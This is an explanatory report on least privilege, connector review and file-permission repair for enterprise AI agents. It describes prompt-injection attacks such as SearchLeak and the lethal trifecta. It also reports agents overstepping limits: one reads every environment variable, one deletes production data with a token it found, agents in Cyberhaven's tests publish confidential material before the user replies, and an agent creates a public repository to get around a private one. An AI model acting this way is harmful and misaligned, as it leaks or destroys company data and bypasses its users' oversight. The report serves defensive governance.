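# Least privilege and data governance for AI agents that search company data and send it through connected tools

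## How connected tools make permission mistakes harder to contain

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. It acts through tools, which are functions it can call, such as searching files or sending an email. Companies connect agents to their documents, mail and code so that employees can assign work in ordinary language. But an agent that can search a company's data and send messages can also send confidential material outside the company, even if no one intends it to.

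Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the access needed for its current task. Data governance means deciding and enforcing who owns data, how sensitive it is, who may use it and how long the company keeps it. Over-sharing, a common lapse in both, means giving more people access to a file or site than need it. When people had to find files by hand, an over-shared file could remain that way for years and do little harm. An agent that can search for the file and send out its contents makes it much easier for the same mistake to cause a leak.

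### One request, from the user's words to an outgoing message

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that call tools repeatedly in a loop. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened, and save the summary in a text file. The agent searches the mail, retrieves the messages and writes the file, and the result of each call affects the next one.

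Tools usually come packaged in connectors, each of which links an agent to an outside service and exposes one or more tools. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by other software. An agent's repositories are the stores it can search, including file shares, mailboxes, ticket systems and code hosts.

A hypothetical company has 100,000 documents, of which 2,000 are sensitive (contracts, salary lists and reorganization plans). The permissions on 1,400 of the sensitive documents are correct. The other 600 are open to all staff by mistake, typically because somebody shared a folder with the whole company for a short project and never restricted access again. The company's assistant is an agent that reads files, mail, tickets and code. It can also send email, request web pages, reply to tickets and push code (upload changes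 to a code repository). It works with the permissions of whichever employee is asking. In real companies, too, agents built inside customer databases and project trackers often run on employees' credentials, and the usual controls on devices and identities miss them, according to *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026).

Suppose an account manager at the invented company types, "Find out why the March delivery to our customer was late, and write to them with an explanation."

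1. The assistant's software passes the request to the model, together with a description of every available tool.
2. The model produces a tool call, a short structured instruction to search files, tickets and mail for the customer and the delivery.
3. The search tool checks what the account manager may read and returns the best matches. Among them are a ticket about the delay and a memo on the planned closure of a warehouse. The memo is one of the 600.
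4. The software adds the matching passages to the text that the model is processing, so that request, ticket and memo now form one run of text.
5. The model produces another tool call, an email telling the customer that the warehouse is short of staff ahead of its closure. The mail tool checks that the account manager may send email, and sends it.

The software correctly applied its settings in both permission checks. The account manager was allowed to open the memo and to write to the customer. Neither check covered whether text from the memo could go to that customer. An employee who had come across the memo would probably have kept it out of the email, and the fictional company had relied on that discretion without making it a rule.

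Least privilege should help, but it is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. The permissions an agent needs depend on the task, which nobody knows until the user states it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent told to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a code-hosting service. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else in GitLab. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. The invented company's assistant has the same permissions for every task, so it nearly always has more access than it needs.

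### Search makes forgotten access usable

The invented company's assistant gives nobody new access rights, but it helps employees find files they could already open and did not know existed. The 600 files open to every employee make up 0.6% of the company's documents. An employee who opened 50 documents at random would expect to find 0.3 of them, and in practice people mostly open their own team's documents. A search tool compares the query with all 100,000 documents and puts the closest matches first, so somebody who asks about salaries gets the salary list. The account manager was not looking for anything secret, but the memo turned up because it mentioned the right warehouse.

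Agents can bring old credentials back into use in the same way. An access token is a credential that a program presents to a service, and it generally works for whoever holds it. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed credentials, points out that a coding agent works in the developer's environment with the developer's credentials. If a token with full administrative rights has sat in a configuration file for six months, the agent may find it. A developer would probably see that the token had nothing to do with the task, but an agent trying to fix a fault may use it.

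*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a November 2026 case in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It then read all the variables on the computer, which are named settings that the machine passes to its programs and where developers often keep passwords. The assistant exposed live production passwords and tokens for human resources systems, and it repeatedly read entire configuration files across 10 sessions. Udinmwen adds that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings.

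Missing files are common, and a person would most likely have asked a colleague for a copy or looked for the one setting that the review needed. The assistant could read every variable on the machine, so its search for one setting exposed all of them. Telling it to be careful would have helped little if warnings did not carry over between sessions. Keeping live passwords out of its reach would have worked in all ten sessions.

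### Tools combine into paths that no data owner approved

Companies tend to approve access one piece at a time. At the invented company, the owners of the file share let staff search it through the assistant. The mail administrator let the assistant send email, and somebody else allowed web requests so that it could look up public information. Each decision was reasonable, but together they opened a path from the file share to any email address or website, and nobody had asked the data's owners about that.

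The assistant reads four kinds of repository and can send data in four ways, which makes 16 paths from a repository to a possible recipient. A few of these paths are the reason for having an assistant, such as reading a ticket in order to answer it. Hardly anyone would have chosen the path from salary files to code pushes. If the company adds a fifth way of sending, it adds four paths, although the person who approves the request sees only one new tool. An agent's effective access is everything it can read or do with all its permissions and tools combined, and it is larger than any single approval suggests.

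Data can leave through actions that do not look like sending, such as requesting a web page. The request delivers the page's address to the server, and that address can include text from a confidential file. A web request is therefore an outgoing channel, meaning a route by which data can leave. *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* (Help Net Security, 2025) covers research on agents that combine web search with access to internal documents. Most teams that deploy this combination assume the agent is working as intended, and the demonstrated attack did not require direct manipulation of the model. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) adds that loading an image or offering the user a link to click can also carry data out.

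MCP makes these combinations easy to build. It is meant to let any agent use any tool. Willison, a software developer who has followed the problem for years, objects that it encourages people to mix tools from different sources that do different things. The file-search tool's developer cannot know whether a user will also install a web-request tool.

### Text the agent reads can redirect it

Nobody outside the company influenced the assistant in the delivery example, but outsiders can put instructions in text that an agent reads, such as incoming email, support tickets and web pages. Prompt injection is text that causes an agent reading it to follow someone else's instructions. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

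The weakness arises because a model receives the user's request and the contents of a retrieved email as one sequence of text, and cannot reliably distinguish which parts carry authority. An attacker with no access to a company mailbox can therefore email an assistant that does have access and ask it to forward password-reset messages. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone induces it to use legitimate authority that they themselves lack.

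Christodorescu and colleagues explain that agents would lose useful behavior if they ignored every instruction that did not come from their user. An agent summarizing one issue may read that it depends on another, and sensibly summarize both. Agents also learn how to use a tool from its documentation. Unwanted instructions redirect an agent by the same mechanism, and differ from useful ones in where they came from and how far they change the task. Current agents have poor means of establishing where an instruction came from. Developers train models to resist injected instructions, and models vary in how often they succeed, but even if a defense works 99% of the time, attackers can look for the 1% of cases where it fails.

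SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, shows what can happen when an AI assistant with an employee's full permissions acts on injected text. Varonis published the original research, *SearchLeak*, on 15 June 2026. Copilot's Enterprise Search looks through a company's mail, meetings and files. An attacker could have obtained the subject lines and contents of emails, including security codes and password-reset links. The attacker could also have obtained calendar entries, meeting notes, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's two main document stores.

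The victim only had to click one link, with no password to enter and no second click, as The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) notes. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters for suspicious links were unlikely to stop it. Copilot treated text in the link as an instruction and searched the victim's data, and two older kinds of web flaw allowed the results to reach the attacker's server. Because Copilot had access to everything the victim could open, the attacker could reach the same data without logging in.

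Microsoft gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated it critical, according to The Next Web. The severity scores were more moderate, at 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* explains that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in early June, before Varonis published its findings, and that customers had nothing to install. Varonis, which sells data security software, described a demonstration by its researchers and reported no theft from a real customer. The same entry method had already worked against the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack that Varonis named Reprompt. UNU, the United Nations University, describes another one-click flaw in that version, called CoSnitch.

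The fix closed one way for data to get out but didn't change any file permissions, and an attacker who gets in through an agent can also reach files that were over-shared by mistake. If the invented company had used Copilot before June, a click by any employee would have let the attacker reach the 600 over-shared documents as well as whatever that employee needed for work. If the company had already corrected those permissions, the same click would have exposed far less.

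### Agents act faster than people review

When people shared files by hand, somebody had to find the file, attach it and choose a recipient, which slowed leaks down and gave colleagues a chance to notice. An agent can do all of this before anyone looks. NHI Mgmt Group, drawing on an account by the security company Aembit, describes a coding agent that found a long-lived token in its workspace and used it to delete a production storage volume along with the backups, all within nine seconds. That agent destroyed data rather than leaking it, but an agent can send an email just as quickly. Even if a company corrects a file permission the day it notices the mistake, it cannot take back a copy that has already reached an outsider.

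In November 2026, Cyberhaven, another data security company, tested whether agents would at least check with their users before disclosing confidential information. The researchers asked agents running on five AI models to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. They gave the agents internal documents that included board papers and customer data, identified as confidential. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs. Agents using the three open-weight models, which anyone can download, disclosed it in 57 of 60 runs, and agents using the other two did so in 30 of 40. The agents often recognized during the task that the material was confidential but disclosed it anyway.

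Cyberhaven had programmed a simulated user to tell the agents to use their own judgment if they asked for permission. In 69 of the 87 disclosures, the agent had not asked the user about the confidential material before disclosing it. In 54, the agent published the material before the user had replied at all, so even a strict reviewer in the user's place could not have prevented them.

The test covered one simulated company and one task, and the purpose of that task was to publish, so the 87% rate is weak evidence of how often agents leak elsewhere. Cyberhaven also sells products in this area, though it left them out of the experiment. The basic result looks sound because human reviewers checked 29 runs, confirmed that confidential information had become public in all of them, and agreed with the automated classification in 26. A company that relies on an employee to catch a bad message needs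 software that holds the message until the employee has responded.

### The lethal trifecta and the leaks it leaves out

In June 2025 Willison reduced the danger to a combination of three capabilities, which he called the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

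An attacker can steal data through an agent that can read private data, takes in text the attacker can write, and can send data somewhere the attacker can see it. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. SearchLeak combined the victim's mailbox, the text in the link, and a web request that left the company. A single connector can also provide all three. One for the code host GitHub could read private code repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and could propose code changes that outsiders could see.

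The trifecta is practical because anyone can apply it with a list of tools, without knowing how well a given model resists injection. Willison distrusts products that promise to detect attacks, and says that catching 95% of them is a failing grade in web security. He lists 14 earlier cases of data theft through AI products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all such flaws, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. No vendor can do this for a customer who has assembled the three capabilities from separate tools. The invented company has combined them in an assistant that reads private files, reads mail and tickets from strangers, and has four ways to send data out.

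Willison was writing about attackers, and the trifecta is a useful test for theft, but it doesn't cover leaks without an attacker. Those require only private data and a way to send it out, and the delivery email at the invented company involved both.

The largest documented example comes from *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026 by Glow, a company that sells security software for employees' computers. Glow found more than 13,000 internal images that coding agents and their tools had published openly on GitHub, from developers at over 300 organizations. The developers had only asked for screenshots to show colleagues that a visual change had worked. GitHub lets people attach images to a private review through a web browser, but agents work through text commands and could not use that feature. They put the images in a public repository instead, where anyone could see them. The images from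 one manufacturer included a utility company's billing records.

Glow reproduced the behavior in its laboratory with Claude Opus 5, a model released in 2026. In its written reasoning, the agent noted that the project was private but treated this as a technical obstacle to displaying the images, so it created a new public repository. The workaround also spread at one software vendor, where more than a dozen agents had written it into their standing instructions within a week and went on to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings of the product. Security teams had little chance of seeing this because 93% of the cases involved repositories under an employee's own username, outside the company's GitHub organization.

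No hostile text appears anywhere in that story, so a filter for prompt injection would have had nothing to block. Other, less direct evidence also suggests that agents can cause harm without an attack. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, also a security vendor, collects 188 cases of damage by agents with no attacker involved. The CI-Work study gave agents simulated office tasks and measured how often they passed on information that did not belong in the setting. The rate of privacy violations ran from 15.8% to 50.9% depending on the model, according to the AI Accelerator Institute. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) attributes the failures to the models' inability to separate useful data from data that is inappropriate in context. The models tested, among them GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, so the exact rates are not a reliable guide to current ones.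 But the agents that were better at completing tasks also tended to commit more violations, which is a reason not to expect greater capability alone to fix the problem.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a joint exercise with its Korean counterpart that tested whether agents could complete common multi-step tasks without leaking sensitive data. The institute notes that agents often need personal or confidential data to work effectively, so a company cannot simply withhold all of it.

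Security teams already count trusted parties who do harm unintentionally as insider threats. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the standards institute NIST and the security center CERT define an insider threat by access, not intent. By those definitions, the invented company's assistant is an insider from the day it is connected. Blocking every message from strangers would protect it against the attacker who emails instructions, but the closure memo would still be open to all staff, and the assistant could still send it to a customer who had asked about a late delivery.

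## Listing agents, connectors and what they can reach

To control its agents, a company first needs to know which ones it has and what they can reach. It will have fewer to track if it uses agents only for tasks that need them.

### Deciding whether a task needs an agent

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States advised organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, warns against ever giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also recommends considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including removing low-value processes.

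Suppose a manager at the invented company wants the assistant to copy the week's ticket totals into a report every Monday. An ordinary script can do this with permission to read one table and write one file, and if nobody reads the report, the company can stop producing it. Answering the question about the late delivery requires deciding where to look next, because the explanation might be in a ticket, a file or an email. That is a reasonable job for an agent, but it involves customer mail and internal files, so it is hard to call non-sensitive.

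Many companies have already gone further than the agencies advise. Among the organizations of 228 IT and security professionals surveyed in January 2026, 67% used agents that automate tasks, and 52% used agents that retrieve data or do research (Help Net Security, *Who owns AI agent access?*). In another survey, 71% of organizations used AI tools that reach core business systems, but only 16% governed that access effectively (Çıtak, 2026, *Only 16% of enterprises effectively govern AI agent access to core systems*). Agents already have access to customer information, financial data and legal documents, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise*.

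Companies that sell access management were involved in all three surveys. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran the first with funding from Aembit. The size of the governance gap is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that agents handle sensitive data at many companies.

The agencies' advice works best as a default. A company can keep new agents away from sensitive data unless a named person explains why the task needs it, then review existing agents by the same rule. The invented company's assistant would keep its access to mail and files only if somebody agreed to take responsibility for that access.

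### What to record about each agent

An inventory entry should let a reviewer work out what an agent could leak without having to ask the person who set it up. This is the entry for the invented company's assistant:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Purpose | Answer questions about orders; help developers fix reported faults |
| Model | Name and version, and the company that runs it |
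| Connectors | Files, mail, tickets and code, each with its version and server address |
| Tools | Every function in those connectors, plus built-in web requests, each marked as reading, changing or sending |
| Credentials | The permissions of whichever employee is asking |
| Readable data | 600 sensitive documents open to all staff by mistake, plus everything else the employee can open |
| Outgoing channels | Email, web requests, ticket replies, code pushes |

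The reviewer can check the other fields against the purpose. This assistant has two unrelated purposes. Because the company connected everything to it, customer service staff can reach the company's code and developers can reach customers' mail, although neither group needs that access.

The data an agent can read is harder to list because it depends on who is asking. The entry should cover the widest access any user has, such as the finance director's, as well as a typical user's.

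Reviewers should mark each tool individually as read-only or not, because they can no longer assume that most tools only read. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), citing Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools, reports that tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

Outgoing channels are easy to miss because some do not come from connectors. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* notes that most AI applications have built-in features, such as web search, file uploads and memory, before anyone adds a connector. Memory can carry sensitive material from one session into a later one. A lookup tool described as read-only can send confidential text out, just as a web request can, because its query goes to whoever runs the service.

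The query may then reach a second AI service. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed all 7,517 tools in the 487 connectors then available for Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. It flagged 386 tools and found that 189 of the connectors contained tools highly likely to call a second AI service. One flagged tool searches Zoom meetings using ordinary-language queries, which Zoom may pass to any of twelve outside AI processors. Some tools in the connector for Box, a file-storage service, use Box's own AI to answer questions about documents.

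The figure of 189 is an estimate, based on judgments about what the tools probably do. PromptArmor also sells connector monitoring, which gives it an interest in finding problems. Still, a company that has approved both Claude and Zoom has not necessarily approved Zoom's twelve processors, which may keep the data, train models on it or store it in another region. The inventory should list every such service as an outgoing channel. If the documentation is unclear, the reviewer has to ask the vendor.

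### Finding agents that nobody registered

An inventory built from approval requests includes only the agents that someone asked to use. At 43% of organizations, more than half of employees regularly use agents, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and many of them can install one without asking.

In August 2026 a large customer of the security company CrowdStrike turned on a feature that looks for agents on employees' computers. The feature found 18,000 agents, of which the customer had approved 300, according to *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026). CrowdStrike's president presented these figures while launching a product. If the count treats every installation as a separate agent, a few popular coding agents on thousands of laptops could account for most of it. In a January 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey with 418 respondents, 82%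 of enterprises had unknown agents. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for that survey.

Agents leave traces on devices, in network traffic and in the records of the services they connect to. Microsoft (2026) offers a preview feature that uses its device security software to find unapproved agents and count the devices and users running them. If a company also sends its internet traffic through Microsoft's monitoring service, its administrators can see how many addresses an agent contacted and how much data it sent. In August the feature covered seven agents or groups of agents, including the desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude. It could block only OpenClaw, and only on company-managed Windows devices.

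A device scan does not reveal an agent that runs inside an online service, such as a customer database. To find such agents, the company has to check which applications its employees have authorized to use their mail, file and code accounts. AI vendors keep some of these records too. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, can show eligible business customers when someone connects or disconnects an account, according to its *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*.

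The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that is not in the registry. Denying access gives people a reason to register the agents they depend on. However, it cannot stop an agent that uses an employee's own login, because the agent's requests reach the service under the employee's identity.

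### Pairing what an agent reads with where it can send

Once the inventory is complete, a reviewer can work out an agent's effective access with a table that has a row for each source the agent reads and a column for each outgoing channel. For each of the 16 pairs at the invented company, the reviewer asks whether the assistant's work requires sending data from that source through that channel.

| Source | Email | Web request | Ticket reply | Code push |
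|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Mail | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Tickets | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Code | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

Only seven pairs of source and channel have a business reason. If the company removes the assistant's ability to make web requests and push code, four sources and two channels remain, which makes eight pairs. The company can remove these abilities without disconnecting whole services. For example, Anthropic lets the owners of a company's Claude account allow a connector to search email but not send it, and individual users cannot override that setting.

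Developers still need to push code, so the company gives them a separate agent that reads tickets and code and can send data out only by pushing code. That agent has 2 pairs, both needed. The original assistant can now lose its access to code, which leaves it with three sources, two channels and 6 pairs. Of the 8 pairs across the two agents, only the one from mail to ticket replies has no business reason. Employees can look things up online with a third agent that has web access but no connection to company data.

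The agencies also recommend separating agents by function and strictly controlling what one agent can pass to another. Without those controls, the assistant could pass a confidential file to the developers' agent, which could then push it to a code repository, even though the company thought it had removed that path.

That leaves the pair from files to email, through which the warehouse memo reached a customer. Removing this pair would make the assistant much less useful, so the company has to control which files the assistant can read and who can receive its emails.

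Reviewing each connector separately would have missed this pair. The mail, ticket and code connectors can each read and send data, so each has one pair of its own. The file connector only reads, and the web tool only sends. Five separate reviews would therefore cover 3 of the 16 pairs and miss the 13 in which data comes in through one connector or tool and leaves through another.

In an example from PromptArmor, a company connects an agent to Confluence, where it keeps internal articles, and to Zendesk, where it answers customers' support tickets. A customer can file a ticket containing a prompt injection that makes the agent read an internal article and post it as the reply. A reviewer might not foresee this, because the Confluence connector only reads and the Zendesk connector could reasonably be expected to send customers only answers to their own tickets. In this example, the agent has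 the lethal trifecta only when both connectors are combined.

### Why an approval goes out of date

A reviewer approves the tools that a connector has on the day of the review, but the connector's developer can change them the next day. From mid-May to the end of June 2026, PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors that were already live in Claude and ChatGPT. Its *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 of them (37%) changed in some way. At that rate, a company with 20 typical connectors would see about seven change in six weeks.

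Developers added 1,686 tools to existing connectors. The connector for Dropbox, a file-storage service, went from 8 tools to 24. The number of tools that could write data rose from 3 to 10, and the number that could delete or overwrite it rose from 0 to 4. In *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps*, OpenAI confirms that Dropbox and three other apps gained new actions, including some that write, and asks administrators to review the permissions.

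Many of the changes were probably harmless, but 21 read-only connectors gained tools that create, edit or delete content, in some cases by sending email. These were fewer than 1% of the connectors tracked, but a company may have approved them because they could not write. If the invented company's file connector gained a way to share documents with outsiders, the reduced assistant would go from 6 pairs to 9 without anyone at the company changing a setting.

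Changes to a connector's text can also matter, because agents use that text to decide when and how to call a tool. During the study, developers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, and 283 connectors began adding their own instructions to the text that the model processes. The Aleph connector includes an instruction to submit feedback whenever a tool returns wrong or incomplete results. That feedback could include the data the user was working on, so one instruction can lead agents to regularly send data out through a new channel.

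PromptArmor has a commercial reason to emphasize change, but independent work also finds a lot of it. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the official public registry of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents through MCP. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51% had changed what they advertised. Those servers make up about a fifth of the 21,643 in the registry. About 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan writes that most of these moves were surely routine, but that neither the registry nor an installed agent can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

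*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry for 89 days and found slower change. About 12% of entries changed within 30 days, and three-quarters of those observed often enough never changed. Both studies can miss changes to a server's tools because registry entries do not contain tool definitions. A server can gain a tool for sending email while its entry stays the same. PromptArmor looked at the tools themselves, which probably explains part of its higher figure.

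A connector's past changes can help a company decide what to check first, but the company still needs to check every connector. PromptArmor suggests using past changes as a guide to future ones, and in Bharti's data the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes. Bharti tested this approach by ranking servers on their earlier changes and rechecking the top 5%, which caught only about 27% of the known servers that later changed. It could not catch changes in new servers, because they had no history.

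### Pinning, comparing and approving again

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent whose permissions the organization checked only when it first deployed the agent. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The agencies recommend limiting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and regularly verifying that these are secure. The connector studies suggest how to do this in practice:

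1. **Pin the approved version.** Save the connector's tools, descriptions, accepted inputs, requested permissions, server address and instructions to the model. If the software runs on the company's own machines, also save a digest, a short code calculated from the package that changes when its contents do.
2. **Compare automatically.** Check the live connector against the saved copy whenever an agent connects to it. Bharti recommends a new review as soon as the digest of a description changes, together with a periodic check of the whole catalog.
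3. **Block changes that extend access.** A new tool, permission, server host, outside AI service or instruction to the model should stay off until somebody approves it. The reviewer should update the table of sources and channels first.
4. **Show other changes side by side.** A reviewer can quickly accept a corrected spelling, but should ask why a tool that used to need an email address now wants a home address as well.
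5. **Give every approval an end date.** The company's own data and permissions change too, so a connector that has stayed the same may still need a different decision.

When an administrator approves a custom MCP server in ChatGPT, ChatGPT keeps a frozen copy of the server's tools and inputs, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. New actions stay off by default, and the administrator can see changes to existing ones before accepting them. But ChatGPT does not notify administrators that a server needs review, and calls to a changed tool may fail. Somebody has to check on a schedule, or administrators may not learn of a change until a user complains.

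For many other ChatGPT apps, administrators can choose to enable all actions that developers add later, enable only read-only ones, or disable them all, according to OpenAI. Disabling them is safest for an agent with access to sensitive data, because even a read-only action may send a query to an outside service. This setting does not affect actions that are already enabled, so administrators have to review those separately.

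Some agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot instead get their current list of tools from the MCP server while they are running, which Microsoft calls dynamic tool discovery. Users receive new features without waiting for the developer to republish the agent. The rollout began with agents that Microsoft publishes. Administrators do not see a fixed list of tools for these agents and cannot turn off dynamic discovery separately, according to a copy of Microsoft's notice in itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors*. They can disable an agent or limit who may use it.

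Microsoft screens new and changed tools before users get them and blocks those that fail. This may stop a malicious tool, but a legitimate one can still create a combination of data access and tools that a particular company would have rejected. If a company cannot pin the tools of an agent with sensitive access, it should restrict the agent to employees who need it or turn the agent off.

When a connector runs on someone else's server, pinning fixes the tool's description, but the vendor can still change the code behind it. A search tool could start passing queries to a new AI service while its name, description and inputs stayed the same. To learn of such a change, the company would need a contract that requires the vendor to give notice before adding a processor.

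## Correcting file permissions and enforcing them in search

To control which files its assistant can read, the invented company has to correct the permissions on the 600 exposed documents and enforce them in the assistant's search.

### How files become open to everyone

Over-sharing usually starts with a shortcut. According to Microsoft, SharePoint's built-in group "Everyone except external users" automatically includes every internal user. If a project leader gives this group access to a folder so that three departments can read a plan, everyone who joins the company later can read it too.

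An "Anyone" sharing link opens a file without a sign-in, and a "People in your organization" link works for any employee. The organization-wide links never expire unless an administrator sets a limit, according to Microsoft's *Set expiration policies for "People in your organization" sharing links*. Administrators have been able to set one since spring 2026, but Topedia's *SharePoint and OneDrive now support expiration policies for "People in your organization" sharing links* notes that the limit applies only to new links.

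For an agent that searches, files open to the company-wide group are a more urgent problem than organization-wide links. An organization-wide link makes a file appear in an employee's search results and in Copilot only after the employee opens the link, although Microsoft does this automatically for up to 100 recipients when someone sends the link by email or chat. If a file is open to the company-wide group, any employee's agent can find it without the employee opening a link first.

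Permissions also spread by inheritance. A SharePoint file inherits its permissions from its folder, the folder from its library, and the library from its site, unless someone has set separate ones. A salary list saved in an open folder is therefore open too, even if nobody shared the list itself. A file with separate permissions keeps them when an administrator restricts the folder, so it can stay open after the folder is closed.

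Outdated access permissions tend to accumulate. Varonis' *State of Data Security Report* (2025) found an average of more than 31,000 stale permissions at each of the 1,000 organizations it covers. At 88% of them, accounts of former employees or contractors still worked. When a site's owner leaves, nobody may know who should have access to it. Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report 2H 2025* counted an average of more than two million records with no current owner per organization.

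### How common over-sharing is

The recent estimates come from companies that sell products to find or fix the problem. Varonis found that 90% of organizations had sensitive files open to all employees through Copilot, with an average of more than 25,000 sensitive folders exposed. Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* (2026) puts the number of exposed sensitive files in a typical company at more than 23,000. Cyera does not explain how it got this figure, and the announcement promotes a free scan.

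Concentric AI, which sells data governance software, looked at its own customers in the first half of 2025 and found that 57% of the records they shared with the whole organization contained sensitive information. The company excluded values below 1,000 because it assumed customers had already dealt with those risks. Excluding those values would tend to raise its averages.

These figures measure different things. Varonis counted folders and Cyera counted files, so their similar totals do not confirm each other. Concentric AI's 57% is the share of widely shared records that are sensitive, so it cannot be compared with the invented company's 30%, which is the share of sensitive documents that are widely shared. A company cannot use these estimates to work out how many exposed files it has, but one that has never checked should expect to find some.

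Survey evidence also suggests that exposure leads to incidents. Nearly one in three organizations using AI in Microsoft 365 reported a data exposure caused by AI, according to HRD's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data*. ShareGate, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, ran the survey. In the same survey, 93% of IT leaders said their governance was ready for AI, so a company's confidence in its own permissions is weak evidence that they are correct.

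### Which sites to repair first

A company with thousands of sites should start with those that hold sensitive material and are open to many people. Microsoft treats a site as high risk when it has several warning signs at once, such as sensitive data with an "Anyone" link, or a public site with no owner. Administrators can run one report on the permissions of every site and another on recent sharing. The sharing report covers only the last 28 days, so it would miss a folder that someone opened to all staff three years ago. Since August 2026, administrators have also been able to list the individual files open through the company-wide groups, according to Microsoft's *New report on Everyone except external users*.

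Suppose the reports at the invented company show this:

| Sites | Exposed sensitive documents | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 240 | Head of HR |
| Contracts | 180 | Legal director |
| Warehouse planning | 120 | None, since the project leader left |
| 20 small project sites | 60 | Mostly none |

The company starts with the human resources and contracts sites. An administrator removes the company-wide group from both and deletes the open links, because an expiry policy would leave existing links working. If it takes time to work out who needs a site, Microsoft's Restricted Access Control can limit the site to one named group in the meantime. People outside the group lose access even if they previously had permission or a link.

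The warehouse site needs an owner before anyone can decide who should read it. SharePoint can flag sites with too few owners and ask owners to confirm the members and sharing settings. The company appoints its operations director, who limits the site to eight people. The assistant can then no longer find the closure memo when the account manager asks why the March delivery was late. It can still find the memo when the operations director asks, and it could still mention the closure in an email to the customer.

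The company can archive sites that are no longer in use. Nobody can open an archived site until an administrator reactivates it. However, archiving preserves permissions, so a site that was open to everyone will be open to everyone again when it is reactivated.

### Why a search can still find the last 60

Repairing three sites has corrected the permissions on 540 of the 600 documents, or 90%. The other 60 are spread over 20 sites, and finding owners for those sites will probably take longer than correcting the first 540 documents did.

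The repair is useful because searches no longer return the 540 documents to people who should not see them. Searches can still return the other 60, because they cover every document the employee may open. If a reorganization plan among those 60 was the best match for a question about job cuts before the repair, it will still be the best match afterward.

Some of the 60 may even become easier to find. Suppose ten documents list salaries, and the company has restricted nine of them. Search no longer shows those nine to most employees, so the tenth moves to the top of their results for any question about pay. One employee is unlikely to ask all 60 questions that would bring up the documents, but hundreds of employees might between them over a year. An agent following an attacker's instructions could run the searches one after another.

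A real company would have more left to fix. If an organization with 25,000 exposed folders, the average Varonis reports, repaired 90% of them, 2,500 would still be open to every employee.

### Hiding a site and removing access to it

The company can hide the 20 small sites from search while it looks for their owners. In Microsoft 365, the Restricted Content Discovery setting keeps a site's files out of company-wide search and Copilot but does not change who can open them. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* recommends it as a way to gain time while a company reviews permissions.

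| | Hiding with Restricted Content Discovery | Removing access |
|---|---|---|
| Can an employee with the address open the file? | Yes | No |
| Can company-wide search and Copilot find it? | No, once the change takes effect | No, once search has the new permissions |
| Does the text stay in Microsoft's index? | Yes | Yes, for people who still have access |
| Who is affected? | Everyone, including people who need the site | Only people who lose access |

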